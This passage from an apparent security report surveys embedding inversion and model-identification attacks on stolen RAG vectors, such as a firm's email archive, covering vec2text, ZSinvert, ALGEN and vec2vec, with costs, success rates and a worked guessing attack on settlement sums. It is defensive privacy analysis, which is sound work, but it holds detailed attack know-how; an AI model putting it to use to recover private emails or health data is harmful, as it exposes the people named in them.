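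Kim and colleagues tested the attack on 200 texts each from MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, and PubMed, a database of medical research. With vectors from text-embedding-3-small, it scored 38 out of 100 on MS MARCO and 36 on PubMed for word overlap with the originals. With a stronger local embedding model, the scores rose to 44 and 39. Results are similar for the two collections because the attack fits W separately for each text and doesn't depend on a training set from one field.

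In one example, the attack recovered the name and purpose of BACnet, a communication protocol for building equipment, but missed the mention of heating and ventilation. An attacker would learn what the passage was about but not its exact wording.

Kim and colleagues also report that their attack scored 6.4 times as high as vec2text on one measure of matching word pairs. That comparison is a poor test of vec2text, because they trained it on only 1,000 pairs, while Morris and colleagues had used millions. Reconstructions from this undertrained version reached an average similarity of only 0.12 with the vectors from text-embedding-3-small. The fully trained version had reached 0.99 on the older OpenAI model. An attacker with time to train vec2text for a known embedding model would still recover short texts better with it than with Kim and colleagues' attack.

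Each text took an average of 2,180 queries totaling 13,880 tokens. The queries for 1 million texts would cost about $1,400 at the 2023 price Morris and colleagues quote, $0.0001 per 1,000 tokens. That price would stop few attackers, but a provider might notice an account that sends 2 billion short, nearly identical texts.

### Inversion without live queries

An attack that trains in advance can avoid that exposure. The attack in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) starts from a row of blanks, one per token. A model that receives the stolen vector fills in all the blanks at once, then refines them over eight passes. Each pass uses the whole text, so an early mistake need not spoil the rest, as it can when a model writes from left to right.

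The attack queries the embedding model only before inversion, to collect training data. Xiao trained a separate inverter for each embedding model. Each inverter has 78 million parameters, about a third of the size of one vec2text model. The training used 2 million texts and their vectors. An attacker can get these vectors from a public model long before stealing anything, so a provider that looks for suspicious queries at the time of the theft would find none.

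On 32-token texts, the inverters predicted between 75% and 81% of tokens correctly, with the best result on the open model Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. At 81.3%, an average reconstruction has 26 tokens right and 6 wrong. If errors were independent, only about one text in 750 would be recovered perfectly (0.813^32 ≈ 0.0013). Errors tend to cluster, so the true share is probably higher, but the attack still seems better suited to getting the gist of many texts than to quoting any of them. An attacker who does have query access could pass the output to a corrector like the one in vec2text, which works even when it starts from random text.

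### Longer chunks and unfamiliar text

Most of these results come from texts of 32 tokens or fewer, while chunks in a RAG system are often several hundred tokens long. Morris and colleagues tested how well vec2text recovers longer texts from sources it was not trained on, using vectors from text-embedding-ada-002. Seputis and colleagues repeated part of the test. Both report BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short runs of words match the original.

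| Texts | Average tokens | BLEU, original study | BLEU, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | 15.7 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| Tweets related to news (Signal1M) | 23.7 | 80.7 | 57.7 |
| Web passages (MS MARCO, the training source) | 72.1 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Passages on climate claims (Climate-FEVER) | 73.4 | 44.9 | 54.8 |
| Wikipedia passages (Natural Questions) | 94.7 | 32.7 | 14.7 |
| Biomedical articles (BioASQ) | 127.4 | 22.8 | 8.6 |
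| News articles (TREC-News) | 128.0 | 14.5 | 7.9 |

Accuracy falls steeply with length in both columns. It also depends on the kind of text. In the original study, the familiar web passages scored 15 points higher than climate passages of almost the same length. The rerun nearly closed that gap but produced much lower scores elsewhere. Seputis and colleagues suspect that Morris and colleagues used unpublished versions of the inversion model, and note that some of the original scores rest on as few as 90 texts. The trend with length is therefore much more reliable than the individual scores.

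For an email archive, use of the recovery figures for unfamiliar text is appropriate unless the attacker has trained an inversion model on emails. An attacker could do so with the public Enron corpus, from which the model would learn how greetings, signatures and forwarded headers look.

Reconstructions of 128-token passages often contain little more than common words. The news articles had a token F1 of 51.5 in the original study. Song and Raghunathan's 2020 approach, which returns an unordered set of words, scored 51 when Morris and colleagues tested it on 32-token passages, so a score near 50 doesn't mean that half the text was recovered as written. A reconstruction at this level could still contain a name or a diagnosis, and an average score can't show whether it does.

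There are no vec2text results for texts longer than 128 tokens. Morris and colleagues say they did not investigate longer texts, although popular embedding models accept thousands of tokens. Kim and colleagues stopped at 32 tokens, as did Xiao, and Elaasar and Lopes stopped at 80 characters. A firm with chunks of 500 tokens can expect the attacks published so far to rarely recover text word for word, but it would be extrapolating from much shorter texts.

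The size of a vector doesn't usefully limit how much text can be recovered from it. With a vocabulary of 30,000, each token takes about 15 bits, so 500 tokens need roughly 930 bytes, less than a third of a 3-kilobyte vector.

A two-line email reply becomes one short chunk with one vector, even if the chunk limit is 500 tokens. A message such as "Reyes is out on the 28th, don't tell Leeds" is well within the length range where vec2text works best. A firm can estimate its exposure from the distribution of chunk lengths in its database, especially the share under about 80 tokens.

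### The cost of inverting an archive

A thief with a whole archive also has to consider the time. ZSinvert takes about 30 seconds per email on one GPU, so for 1 million emails:

1,000,000 × 30 seconds = 30,000,000 seconds, or about 347 GPU-days

With 100 GPUs, the job would take three and a half days and cost about $8,300 at the assumed rent of $1 per GPU-hour. That covers only the first 32 tokens of each email and assumes that the firm embedded those tokens on their own. A real database with three chunks per email would hold 3 million vectors, mostly of longer passages, so the job would cost at least three times as much and give worse results.

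Vec2text is faster once someone has trained it. Elaasar and Lopes needed about 55 minutes on one GPU for 800 texts embedded with text-embedding-3-small, or 4.1 seconds per text. One million texts of that size would take about 48 GPU-days, plus 13 for training. Much of the running time is spent waiting for OpenAI's servers. With GTR-base, which runs on the attacker's own machine, a million texts would take about 22 GPU-days. These figures are for five rounds with one candidate, and the settings that gave 92% would take many times longer. Seputis and colleagues found that, for a given running time, adding rounds usually improves the result more than widening the beam.

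At these speeds, training vec2text saves time overall only for more than about 43,000 texts, because training takes 308 GPU-hours and saves 26 seconds per text. The comparison is rough, since the experiments used different texts and settings, but it suggests that a thief with a single mailbox would choose a method like ZSinvert, while a thief with many archives from the same embedding model would train an inverter. Xiao's small model should be faster than either because it needs only eight passes and doesn't wait for a server.

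Few thieves need to invert the whole archive. Anyone who can query the embedding model can embed a phrase such as "employee dismissed after illness", rank the stolen vectors by their similarity to it and invert only the closest 1,000. At 30 seconds each, inverting them takes one GPU a little over eight hours. The ranking is an ordinary similarity search, which a laptop can run over a million vectors in seconds. A firm should therefore base its estimate on the time needed to invert its few hundred most sensitive emails, and use the 347 GPU-days only as the estimate for the whole archive.

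## Estimating the risk when the embedding model is unknown

Nearly all the attacks described so far need the embedding model, either to check guesses or to produce training data. A firm might therefore try to protect its vectors by keeping its model's name secret or by using a private model that outsiders can't query.

The length of a stolen vector narrows down which model produced it. Of the 13 open models on which Raelijohn and colleagues tested identification, four produce 384 numbers per vector, six produce 768, two produce 1,024, and only Qwen3-Embedding-4B produces 2,560. A thief with vectors of 768 numbers could take one email whose text is known, embed it with each of the six models and see which result appears in the stolen database. A script or configuration file on the same server may also name the model, which would make this test unnecessary.

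### Identifying a model from its search results

Someone who has no vectors can also identify the model. In Raelijohn and colleagues' attack, the attacker sends queries to a RAG system and sees which documents it retrieves, but not their order or scores. The attacker has a copy of the same documents, runs each query through every candidate model and compares the results using the Jaccard index:

J = |S_v ∩ S_c| / |S_v ∪ S_c|

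S_v is the set of documents that the system retrieved and S_c is the set that the candidate model retrieved. Suppose the system returns documents 4, 9 and 17, and a candidate returns 4, 9 and 30. The two sets share two of the four distinct documents, so J = 2/4 = 0.5. The same model would have returned the same three documents, so the attacker rules out any candidate that scores below 1 and continues until only one candidate is left.

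Raelijohn and colleagues had a language model write 7,433 questions about some 7,400 web passages. When the system returned three passages per question, 1,249 of the questions (17%) each ruled out every wrong model. With five passages, 4,547 (61%) did. Even at the lower rate, an attacker choosing questions at random would need about six on average, and fewer in practice, because questions that rule out only some candidates also help.

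Unusual inputs worked even better. Raelijohn and colleagues wrote 11 random strings, 11 instructions such as "Short answer only" and 11 questions about the system itself, and all 33 ruled out every wrong model. These inputs also worked in a test of AnythingLLM, an open-source RAG application, with three embedding models. AnythingLLM's language model generally refused to answer the random strings, but the application still showed the passages it had retrieved.

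These figures are counts of useful queries, not an accuracy rate. The method can't rule out the right model if that model is on the list and the attacker has an exact copy of the documents. An outsider doesn't have a copy of a private mail archive, and a colleague has only part of it. The risk is greater if the firm uses the same model to search its public help pages, because an attacker can copy those. The attacker would also have to split the pages into chunks the same way the firm does. Raelijohn and colleagues did not test how much chunk size matters, and they did not test commercial models such as OpenAI's.

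Some systems add a reranker, a second model that reorders the retrieved passages and keeps the best few. When only the target system had a reranker, the number of useful questions rose from 1,249 to 1,860. This increase doesn't show that rerankers help attackers, because the experiment counted only mismatches with wrong models. A reranker changes which passages come back, so the right model might also fail to match unless the attacker copies the reranker.

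A minimum similarity score for retrieved passages hinders the attack but can also hide relevant passages from users. The last three columns show the share of relevant passages still in each model's top 1,000 results.

| Minimum similarity | Questions that identify the model | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | gtr-t5-base | e5-large-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,249 | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| 0.50 | 580 | 93% | 98% | 98% |
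| 0.60 | 194 | 82% | 98% | 98% |
| 0.75 | 8 | 39% | 77% | 98% |

Because e5-large-v2 gives almost every passage a score above 0.75, the threshold does not harm its retrieval results and probably does little to conceal that a system uses this model. Hiding the retrieved passages from users would block the attack as tested, but it would also prevent users from checking the answers against their sources.

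### Learning a translation from leaked pairs

If the model is private, identifying it doesn't help the attacker, who can instead learn to translate its vectors into those of a model they do have. This is easiest with pairs of texts and their vectors from the unknown model. For example, a supplier who has emailed the firm knows the text of those emails and can match each one to its vector using the sender and date in the stolen records.

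The attack in *ALGEN* needs few pairs. The attacker first trains a model to turn the vectors of a familiar embedding model into text, using 150,000 public texts and about three hours on one GPU. This step doesn't involve the victim. The attacker then embeds the leaked texts with the familiar model and fits a linear map between the two sets of vectors:

W = (E_VᵀE_V)⁻¹ E_VᵀE_A

The rows of E_V are the leaked vectors, and the rows of E_A are the familiar model's vectors for the same texts. The matrix W minimizes the sum of squared differences between E_V W and E_A. When there are fewer pairs of vectors than dimensions in a leaked vector, many matrices fit equally well, and the standard method, the pseudo-inverse, gives the one with the smallest sum of squared entries. Multiplying any other stolen vector by W converts it to an approximation of the familiar model's vector, from which the trained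 model writes out the text.

*ALGEN* reports results in Rouge-L, a score from 0 to 100 for how much wording two texts share in the same order. One leaked pair gave a score of about 10, only slightly above the 7 for random vectors. Thirty pairs gave more than 20, and 1,000 pairs gave between 38 and 46, depending on the embedding model. The attack scored 41 on two OpenAI models, including the newer text-embedding-3-large. It could have scored at most about 54, its score on the familiar model's own vectors.

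Scores were about a quarter lower when the attacker had trained on a different kind of text. The attack also recovered specific details less well than general wording. On OpenAI vectors, its F1 score was 34 for organisations and 14 for dates, so it might reveal that Marsh's email concerns a dismissal but would probably get the date, 28 March, wrong.

*Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (Huang, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) used more pairs of leaked texts and their vectors to build a surrogate for the unknown model. The surrogate is an ordinary embedding model followed by an adapter, a small layer that converts its vectors. Training adjusts the adapter until the surrogate's vectors for the leaked texts, and the similarities between those vectors, nearly match the unknown model's. The attacker can then query the surrogate as often as necessary to train an inversion model.

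With 2,000 pairs, the attack scored about half as high as an attacker who could query the real model. With 8,000 pairs it scored over 70% as high, and with 16,000 about as high. Using a different model for the surrogate changed the score by less than two percentage points, so the attacker doesn't need one that resembles the victim's. On vectors from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the attack with 8,000 pairs achieved a Rouge-L of 22 for Wikipedia text and 13 for news. *ALGEN* scored higher with 1,000 pairs, though on different texts.

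Huang and colleagues report much better results on the first sentences of hospital notes. With only 4,000 pairs, they recovered 99% of patients' ages and 79% of diseases. But in all three of their examples, the reconstruction matches the original except for one or two synonyms, such as "a past of cardiomyopathy" for "a history of cardiomyopathy". They also enlarged the training data with slightly reworded copies of the leaked notes. If any test notes or close duplicates were among the leaked ones, the attack may have reproduced training text rather than inverted the vectors. With twice as many pairs, the same attack on the same embedding model scored only 19 on Wikipedia text, so the hospital figures need confirmation on notes that are clearly separate from the training data.

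Secretly rotating the vectors has the same weakness as keeping the model secret. In *SHARD*, Kurilenko (2026) undid such a rotation using about half as many pairs as each vector has dimensions.

### Translating without any pairs

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, showed that an attacker may not need any texts paired with their vectors from the unknown model. Their method, vec2vec, needs only the stolen vectors and a collection of other texts in the same language, which the attacker embeds with a known model. It works because texts that are close together in one embedding model are mostly close together in another, even though the two models give the same text very different vectors. If both models place dismissal letters close to sick notes and far from projector requests, the method can use the overall pattern of distances to match regions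 of one model's embedding space to regions of the other's.

The translation from the unknown model to the known one has three parts:

F₁ = B₂ ∘ T ∘ A₁

The input adapter A₁ converts a vector from the unknown model into a shared format. A network T, which both models use, processes it, and the output adapter B₂ converts the result into the known model's format. The reverse translation is F₂ = B₁ ∘ T ∘ A₂. Without pairs, there are no correct answers to train on, so vec2vec combines four indirect tests:

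- **Adversarial loss:** a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell translated vectors from real ones, while the translator learns to fool it. Other discriminators do the same in the shared format.
- **Reconstruction:** a vector converted to the shared format and straight back should be unchanged, so training reduces ‖B₁(T(A₁(x))) − x‖².
- **Cycle consistency:** a vector translated to the other model and back should also return to where it started, so training reduces ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖².
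- **Preserved distances:** two texts should be as similar after translation as before. In simplified form, training reduces (xᵢ · xⱼ − F₁(xᵢ) · F₁(xⱼ))², where xᵢ and xⱼ are two vectors from the same model.

The adversarial loss alone does not penalize a translation that produces realistic vectors for the wrong texts. For one pair of models, removing either the cycle-consistency loss or the distance-preservation loss reduced the share of correct matches from 91% to zero.

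Jha and colleagues trained each translator on 1 million Wikipedia passages per model, with no passage in both sets. They then translated new vectors and checked whether, out of 8,192 vectors, the correct one was closest to the translation. The table shows the range across pairs of models. The related models are all built on BERT, an older language model.

| Models | Text | Correct match, no translation | Correct match, vec2vec |
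|---|---|---|---|
| Related | Wikipedia | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Unrelated | Wikipedia | 0% | 82–100% |
| Related | Medical records | 59–100% | 46–100% |
| Unrelated | Medical records | 0% | 1–60% |

Embeddings from related models hardly need translating, and translating embeddings of medical records could even make them match less often. Between two of the related models, GTE and E5, 98% of the medical embeddings matched without translation, but only 54% to 60% matched after it.

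The medical test differs somewhat from a real theft because the translators had been trained on Wikipedia vectors from both models. A thief would have no such vectors from the unknown model and would train on the stolen medical vectors instead, which might work better. The Wikipedia test favors the attacker because both sets of texts came from the same source. An attacker with stolen email vectors could come close to this match by using the Enron corpus.

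Finding the right match among 8,192 vectors is also much easier than recovering the text. The translated Wikipedia vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.74 to 0.92 with the correct ones. In the vec2text example, a guess whose embedding had a similarity of 0.99 with the target still contained errors. Translated vectors are therefore unlikely to yield exact wording, but they revealed some information about up to 80% of a small sample of Enron emails, as well as some patients' diseases.

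### How many vectors the thief needs

Jha and colleagues also reduced the number of vectors from the unknown model while keeping 1 million from the known one. They did this for a single pair of unrelated models, GTE and GTR.

| Vectors from the unknown model | Correct match | Average rank of the correct vector |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 1,462 |
| 50,000 | 81% | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | 85% | 4.5 |
| 500,000 | 92% | 2.7 |
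| 1,000,000 | 92% | 2.7 |

With 10,000 vectors, the translation achieves a better average rank than the roughly 4,096 expected by chance, but it is of little use to a thief. It starts to work somewhere between 10,000 and 50,000 vectors.

Training often fails, however, when the models are unrelated. Only 3 of 15 such runs reached 80% correct matches within a fixed training period, compared with 14 of 15 for related models. A thief would therefore need five runs on average for one success. Jha and colleagues stopped their shorter runs after two days. Five runs of that length would take 10 GPU-days, or $240 at the assumed $1 per hour. The thief would also have to recognise the successful run without knowing the right answers, perhaps by inverting a few vectors from each run and seeing which produced sensible text.

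*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) removed most of this difficulty by replacing the neural networks with a single linear map. The program sorts each set of vectors into 20 clusters and matches clusters between the sets by comparing how similar each one is to the others in its set. It repeats this 30 times to average out bad matches. It then pairs each vector with the average of the 50 vectors in the other set whose positions relative to the clusters are most similar, fits a rotation to these approximate pairs, and refines it over many rounds.

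Dar tested the same 20 combinations of text models as Jha and colleagues, also on Wikipedia passages, and found the correct match for 96% to 100% of vectors. Each run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, and three runs per combination gave almost identical results. The exception was GTE and GTR, which needed more clusters and still failed occasionally, although even the failures matched about 90% of vectors. Dar set aside 8,192 of the 60,000 passages for testing and divided the rest between the two models. The attack therefore needed only about 26,000 vectors from the unknown model.

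*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on a harder task, translating between image vectors and caption vectors. Across 21 pairs of vision and language models, vec2vec was generally close to chance, while mini-vec2vec recovered much of the broad structure. A new method, GeoWarP, also starts from clusters but searches more thoroughly for the best way to match them. It beat mini-vec2vec on 17 of the pairs. On average, 15% of the candidates were still closer than the correct one, so the translation captured broad topics but could not pick out individual captions.

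### Which archives and models are at risk

The average Enron mailbox holds about 3,450 messages, which gives 10,350 vectors at three chunks per email. Three such mailboxes exceed the 26,000 vectors that mini-vec2vec used, and five exceed the 50,000 at which vec2vec worked. But duplicates add little, and Ryan and colleagues removed 63% of the Enron emails as copies. If only distinct messages count, a thief would need about seven mailboxes for mini-vec2vec and 13 for vec2vec.

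A firm with more than a few employees should therefore assume that its archive is large enough. The threshold for email is uncertain, because one firm's messages cover fewer topics than Wikipedia and their clusters may be harder to match. A single mailbox is probably too small for vec2vec, but nobody has published a test of mini-vec2vec at that size. If a few hundred pairs have leaked, the size of the archive no longer matters.

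A private model made by fine-tuning a public one is the least secret choice of model. GTE, E5 and Stella were trained separately from the same starting point, and their vectors for Wikipedia text match almost perfectly without any translation between models. A fine-tuned model's vectors may match those of its original just as closely.

An embedding model with a different design doesn't guarantee protection either. Vec2vec matched 88% to 92% of vectors between GTE and Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which has a different architecture and is 37 times the size, though each match was among only 1,024 candidates. Vec2vec did worst with CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, where it matched 0% to 72%. But CLIP reads at most 77 tokens at a time, so it is a poor choice for searching email.

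A firm can estimate how well its private model protects its embeddings by measuring the centered kernel alignment (CKA) between that model and several popular public ones. For text models, CKA compares the similarities that two models assign to the same texts. Schnaus and colleagues found that it predicts how well translation without pairs works between image and text models, and the same probably holds between two text models. A thief can't calculate CKA without pairs, but the firm can embed a few thousand of its own emails with each model. A high score with any public model suggests that the private model offers little protection. Low scores don't rule out the risk, because a public model that the firm didn't test might score higher, and a thief might have leaked pairs to use in other attacks.

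## Judging which facts in an email leak

A thief who has the vector of Helen Marsh's email can do harm without recovering her exact wording. A clumsy paraphrase is enough if it names Daniel Reyes and mentions his illness, but a fluent copy with the wrong name may expose nobody. The table groups the facts in such an email by kind. For each kind, it lists the texts researchers have used when trying to recover such facts from vectors.

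| Kind of fact | In Marsh's email | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | A dismissal | Enron emails, with a very loose measure; tweets |
| Names of people | Daniel Reyes | Short extracts from clinical notes |
| Names of companies | The solicitors' firm | General text |
| Dates | 28 March | General text, with poor results |
| Sums and account numbers | The settlement offer | Page images; no recovery rate for emails |
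| Health conditions | Reyes's diagnosis | Patient records; no recovery rate for emails |
| Authorship | Marsh wrote it | Single sentences |
| Who deals with whom | Marsh, Okafor and the solicitors | No known test |

### Two tests on Enron emails

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, tested their attack, ZSinvert, on the first 32 tokens of Enron emails, usually the subject line and a sentence or two. GPT-4 compared each reconstruction with the original and judged whether it revealed anything. The leakage rate, the share judged to reveal something, was above 80% for every embedding model tested.

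| Embedding model | Word overlap (F1, 0 to 100) | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 64 | 86% |
| GTE-Qwen2-1.5B | 22 | 92% |
| GTE | 35 | 82% |
| GTR | 30 | 88% |

One of their examples is an email about a picture:

| Part | Original | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Re: St. Lucie County | Congratulations St Lucie |
| First sentence | I'm printing as we speak. | printing. |
| Second sentence | I'm so excited about that picture making money! | yes my picture making the money so exciting now!!! |

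Someone who stole the embedding would learn the place, the printing and the hope of earning money from a picture. The attack added the congratulations, which were not in the email.

The judge answered the question "Does the reconstructed email leak any information about the original email?" For Marsh's email, even "A manager writes about staff" would deserve a yes, so the leakage rate would count it the same as a sentence giving Reyes's name, illness and leaving date. In the results above, the model with the lowest word overlap has the highest leakage rate. Perhaps its reconstructions were good paraphrases, or perhaps the judge answered yes to almost anything that sounded like office correspondence.

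A control could settle this. The judge would compare each reconstruction with an unrelated email, and the share of yes answers would show how often two business emails have something in common by chance. Zhang and colleagues report no such control. If L is the leakage rate and c is the rate for unrelated emails, a rough estimate of the share that really leaked is

(L − c) / (1 − c)

This assumes the judge flags every real leak and wrongly flags a fraction c of the other reconstructions. If c is 40%, a measured leakage rate of 82% would fall to 70% after correction. If c is 75%, it would fall to 28%.

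Zhang and colleagues also don't say how many emails they tested. All four rates are even whole percentages, which would fit a sample of 50. With 50 emails, a rate of 88% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so the ranking of the four models would be unreliable.

Jha and colleagues asked GPT-4o the same question about 50 Enron emails in a harder test. The attacker did not know the embedding model, so had to translate the vectors with vec2vec before running ZSinvert on them. For some pairs of models, GPT-4o found information about up to 40 of the 50 emails (80%) in the reconstructions. That figure is the best of several pairs, so luck probably raised it, and Jha and colleagues don't report a control with unrelated emails either. The lower rates for other pairs at least show that GPT-4o rejected many reconstructions.

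The published examples suggest which facts translation preserves. An email to John about trades for 3/1/02 became "future transactions may await John G", which keeps the first name and the general subject but loses the date. A notice that an expense report was ready for approval became an "upcoming expense statement", with the placeholder "YYYY MM" in front of a month.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that giving an outside service the embeddings of confidential documents amounts to giving it the documents. That is a sensible rule for handling vectors, but it overstates their Enron results, because the test covers only the openings of emails and doesn't measure which facts the attack recovered. Longer emails may leak too, since on web passages embedded with Contriever, word overlap between the recovered and original text stayed between 48 and 53 as the length rose from 16 to 128 tokens. At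 that level, though, much of the overlap may be common words.

*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) uses a stricter measure. Software marks the named entities in each original, such as people and places, and the score is the attack's accuracy in predicting those words. The paper also calls this score "leakage", but it isn't comparable with the Enron rates. This measure has the opposite weakness, because a reconstruction that revealed Marsh's phrase "missed eleven weeks since his diagnosis" might get no credit, since the phrase names nobody. A better test for email would list the facts in each original by kind beforehand, then count how many a reader could state correctly after seeing only the reconstruction.

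### Names of people and companies

The evidence is strongest for people's names. Morris and colleagues tested vec2text on clinical notes from MIMIC-III, a medical research database originally released without patients' names. Other researchers had made a version with invented names in the gaps. Morris's team used only the notes from that version that contained at least one name, and cut each to 32 tokens.

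| Recovered from GTR-base vectors | First guess only | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| First names | 40% | 94% |
| Last names | 28% | 95% |
| Full names | 11% | 89% |
| Whole notes, word for word | 0% | 26% |

The attack was trained on Wikipedia, and the names in the notes were invented, so the rest of a note gives few clues to them. Most of the 89% must therefore have come from the vectors, which makes this much better evidence than the Enron leakage rates.

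Counting only exact matches may understate the risk. In one note, the recovered text read "Rhona Arpson" instead of "Rhona Arntson", which counts as a failure. A thief with a list of patients would still know who was meant, and one with a staff directory would be able to identify people in an email archive the same way.

The attack recovered medical content less reliably than names. It was best at recovering general words, such as "arrived" and "transferred", and worst at detailed descriptions, such as "hypoxic" or the time a patient came off a ventilator. A thief might therefore learn who a note is about without learning exactly what happened to them.

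These results apply to very short texts. In a 32-token text, a full name is a large part of what the vector has to represent, so the 89% figure is a reasonable warning about a two-line email with a signature. Morris and colleagues did not measure name recovery from longer notes, so the figure is weak evidence about a name mentioned once in a 500-token chunk.

There is less evidence on company names. The *ALGEN* attack scored only 34 out of 100 for organisations. One reconstruction by Jha and colleagues turned "Enron" into "NROn", which a reader could still recognise.

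### Topics and diagnoses: searching by meaning

A thief can learn what emails are about without reconstructing any of them. The thief only needs to embed a phrase such as "redundancy plans" with the model that produced the stolen vectors, then rank those vectors by similarity to it. Emails about job cuts should come near the top even if the senders wrote "restructuring" or "headcount". If the records also contain senders and dates, the thief learns who discussed redundancies and when.

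This is the search the firm built the database to perform, so a better embedding model also makes the stolen vectors more useful to an attacker. The search also works on chunks of several hundred tokens, a length at which nobody has shown that inversion can recover much wording. It is probably the most practical attack on the vectors of a large archive.

Jha and colleagues measured something similar on 8,192 patient records. They embedded the names of 2,673 diseases and other conditions, found the ten closest to each record's vector, and counted a success if at least one was correct. The table gives the range of success rates across pairs of related (BERT-based) and unrelated models.

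| What the attacker does | Related models | Unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| Embeds the disease names with the right model | 96–100% | 76–100% |
| Uses another model without translating | 40–98% | 3–20% |
| Translates the records' vectors with vec2vec | 36–90% | 9–36% |

Translation helped in 12 of the 14 unrelated combinations and hurt in all six related ones. The first row matters more to most firms, because a thief can usually use the right model. Judging by that row, a stolen vector seems at first to reveal a diagnosis almost every time.

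But the test is easier than it sounds, because a patient record may list many conditions and naming any one of them counts as a success. The attacker also can't tell which of the ten suggestions is right. Jha and colleagues don't report how often the ten most common conditions would include a correct one, so we can't tell how much the vectors add. On tweets, where the attacker had one guess among 19 topics, the right model succeeded only 24% to 34% of the time.

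An attacker looking for one fact could do better by training a model to detect it. The 2022 survey *Differential Privacy in Natural Language Processing* calls this keyword inference and notes that the attacker only needs to know roughly what kind of text the vectors represent. For example, someone who has stolen a personnel department's vectors could embed a few hundred invented emails, half of which mention an illness, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart.

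There is no comparable figure for diagnoses in text embedded by current commercial models. Elaasar and Lopes counted how many health-related instructions they could reconstruct word for word, and state that their results do not establish how often sensitive attributes leak. Their count may leave out reconstructions that name the condition but get other words wrong, and may include exact ones that contain nothing personal.

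### Dates, sums and account numbers: checking guesses

Embeddings represent numbers poorly for search. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the right answer might mention a 20% stake and the wrong one a 5% stake. On average, the right answer's vector was closer to the question's in 54% of cases, compared with 50% for random choice. A thief who searched for "settlements above £15,000" could therefore expect to find settlements, but the search would barely separate those above £15,000 from those below.

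In another test, Deng and colleagues wrote 1,000 versions of a sentence about a shareholding, with the number in it running from 1 to 1,000. The embeddings of neighbouring versions had similarities close to 1. The surrounding words largely determine the vector, so changing the number moves it only slightly.

A slight movement may still be enough to identify the number. Deng and colleagues trained a linear model to predict the number from the vector and report an adjusted R² of 1.03 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. R² measures how much of the variation a model explains, and neither version of it can meaningfully exceed 1. The adjustment breaks down here because each vector has more dimensions (1,536) than there were test sentences. If there were 300 test sentences, as their description implies, reversing the adjustment gives

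1 − R² = 0.03 × (1,536 + 1 − 300) / 299 ≈ 0.12

The linear model would then have explained about 88% of the variation. Some of that may come from the surrounding words, since many questions came in pairs with the same threshold. The result is weak evidence that a vector can reveal the rough size of a sum, and this needs a proper test.

A thief who already knows most of a text can go further by checking guesses. Suppose a former employee who once received a settlement letter steals the firm's vectors. The firm uses the same letter for everyone, so the thief knows every word of it except the name and the sum. The record shows that this copy went to Daniel Reyes. If offers are multiples of £500 between £1,000 and £100,000, that leaves 199 possible letters. The thief embeds each one and compares it with the stolen vector. With three numbers per vector instead of 1,536, and a stolen vector of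 (1, 2, 2), some of the results might be:

| Sum in the guess | Vector of the guess | Similarity to the stolen vector |
|---|---|---|
| £18,000 | (1, 2, 1.9) | 0.9997 |
| £18,500 | (1, 2, 2) | 1.0000 |
| £25,000 | (1.2, 2, 1.8) | 0.9956 |

The offer was £18,500. All three scores are high, but only the correct letter produces the same vector. At 120 tokens per letter, the 199 guesses use 23,880 tokens, which would cost about a quarter of a cent at OpenAI's 2023 price. If the database stores rounded numbers, the thief can round the guesses' vectors the same way.

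However, this method is reliable only if the attacker knows the exact wording of the rest of the letter. If the firm has since reworded one sentence, none of the guesses will score 1. The unknown wording may then affect the similarity more than the amount does, and the highest-scoring guess may contain the wrong amount. Marsh's email to Okafor is fairly safe from this attack because nobody could guess all of it. Pay letters, appointment reminders and automatic payment notices are much more exposed.

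Guessing an account number takes more work but is not always impractical. An eight-digit number has 100 million possible values. Trying them all in a 20-token payment notice would take 2 billion tokens and cost about $200 at the same price. It is unknown whether this would succeed, because Deng and colleagues tested whole numbers of at most four digits in their main experiment, and nobody seems to have measured whether vectors reliably separate two long account numbers.

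There is also no recovery rate for account numbers inside emails. The survey *Differential Privacy in Natural Language Processing* reports that attacks on text with a fixed format have worked, especially with certain embedding models. Seputis and colleagues ran the closest recent test, on passwords embedded alone, and seldom recovered hard ones. The *ALGEN* attack scored 14 out of 100 on dates. Vec2text corrected a wrong date of birth in the example that Morris and colleagues published, but one example doesn't provide a rate.

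### Authors and contacts

Most emails identify their sender in the record or the signature, so leaked authorship matters mainly for messages that conceal it, such as an anonymous complaint or a comment in a staff survey. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, found that sentence vectors can reveal who wrote the sentences if the attacker has a few examples labelled with their authors. A stolen email archive contains many such examples, because its other records name their senders.

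That result comes from older embedding models, and no one appears to have run such a test on emails. The survey also cites a 2002 study that predicted an author's gender with about 80% accuracy from simple features of the text. Because that study used the text directly, it shows that writing style carries information about gender but not that an embedding preserves it.

The sender and recipient fields usually show who deals with whom. If the firm has removed them, a thief can invert the embeddings of short messages and look for names in the greetings and signatures. Replies that quote the same earlier email should also have similar embeddings, which could let a thief group them into conversations. Both methods are plausible, but nobody has published a measurement of how many contacts they would reveal.

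A thief who has a copy of one email can also embed it and look for its vector in the stolen database. A match shows that the firm stored the message, and the thief can also read any date or folder name in the record. The match will be exact only if the thief splits the copy into chunks the same way the firm did.

### Indexes with many vectors per page

The results so far concern indexes with one vector per chunk. Some search systems instead treat each page as an image, divide it into patches and store a vector for every patch. These systems handle tables and scanned pages well, so a firm might use one for email attachments such as Marsh's settlement spreadsheet.

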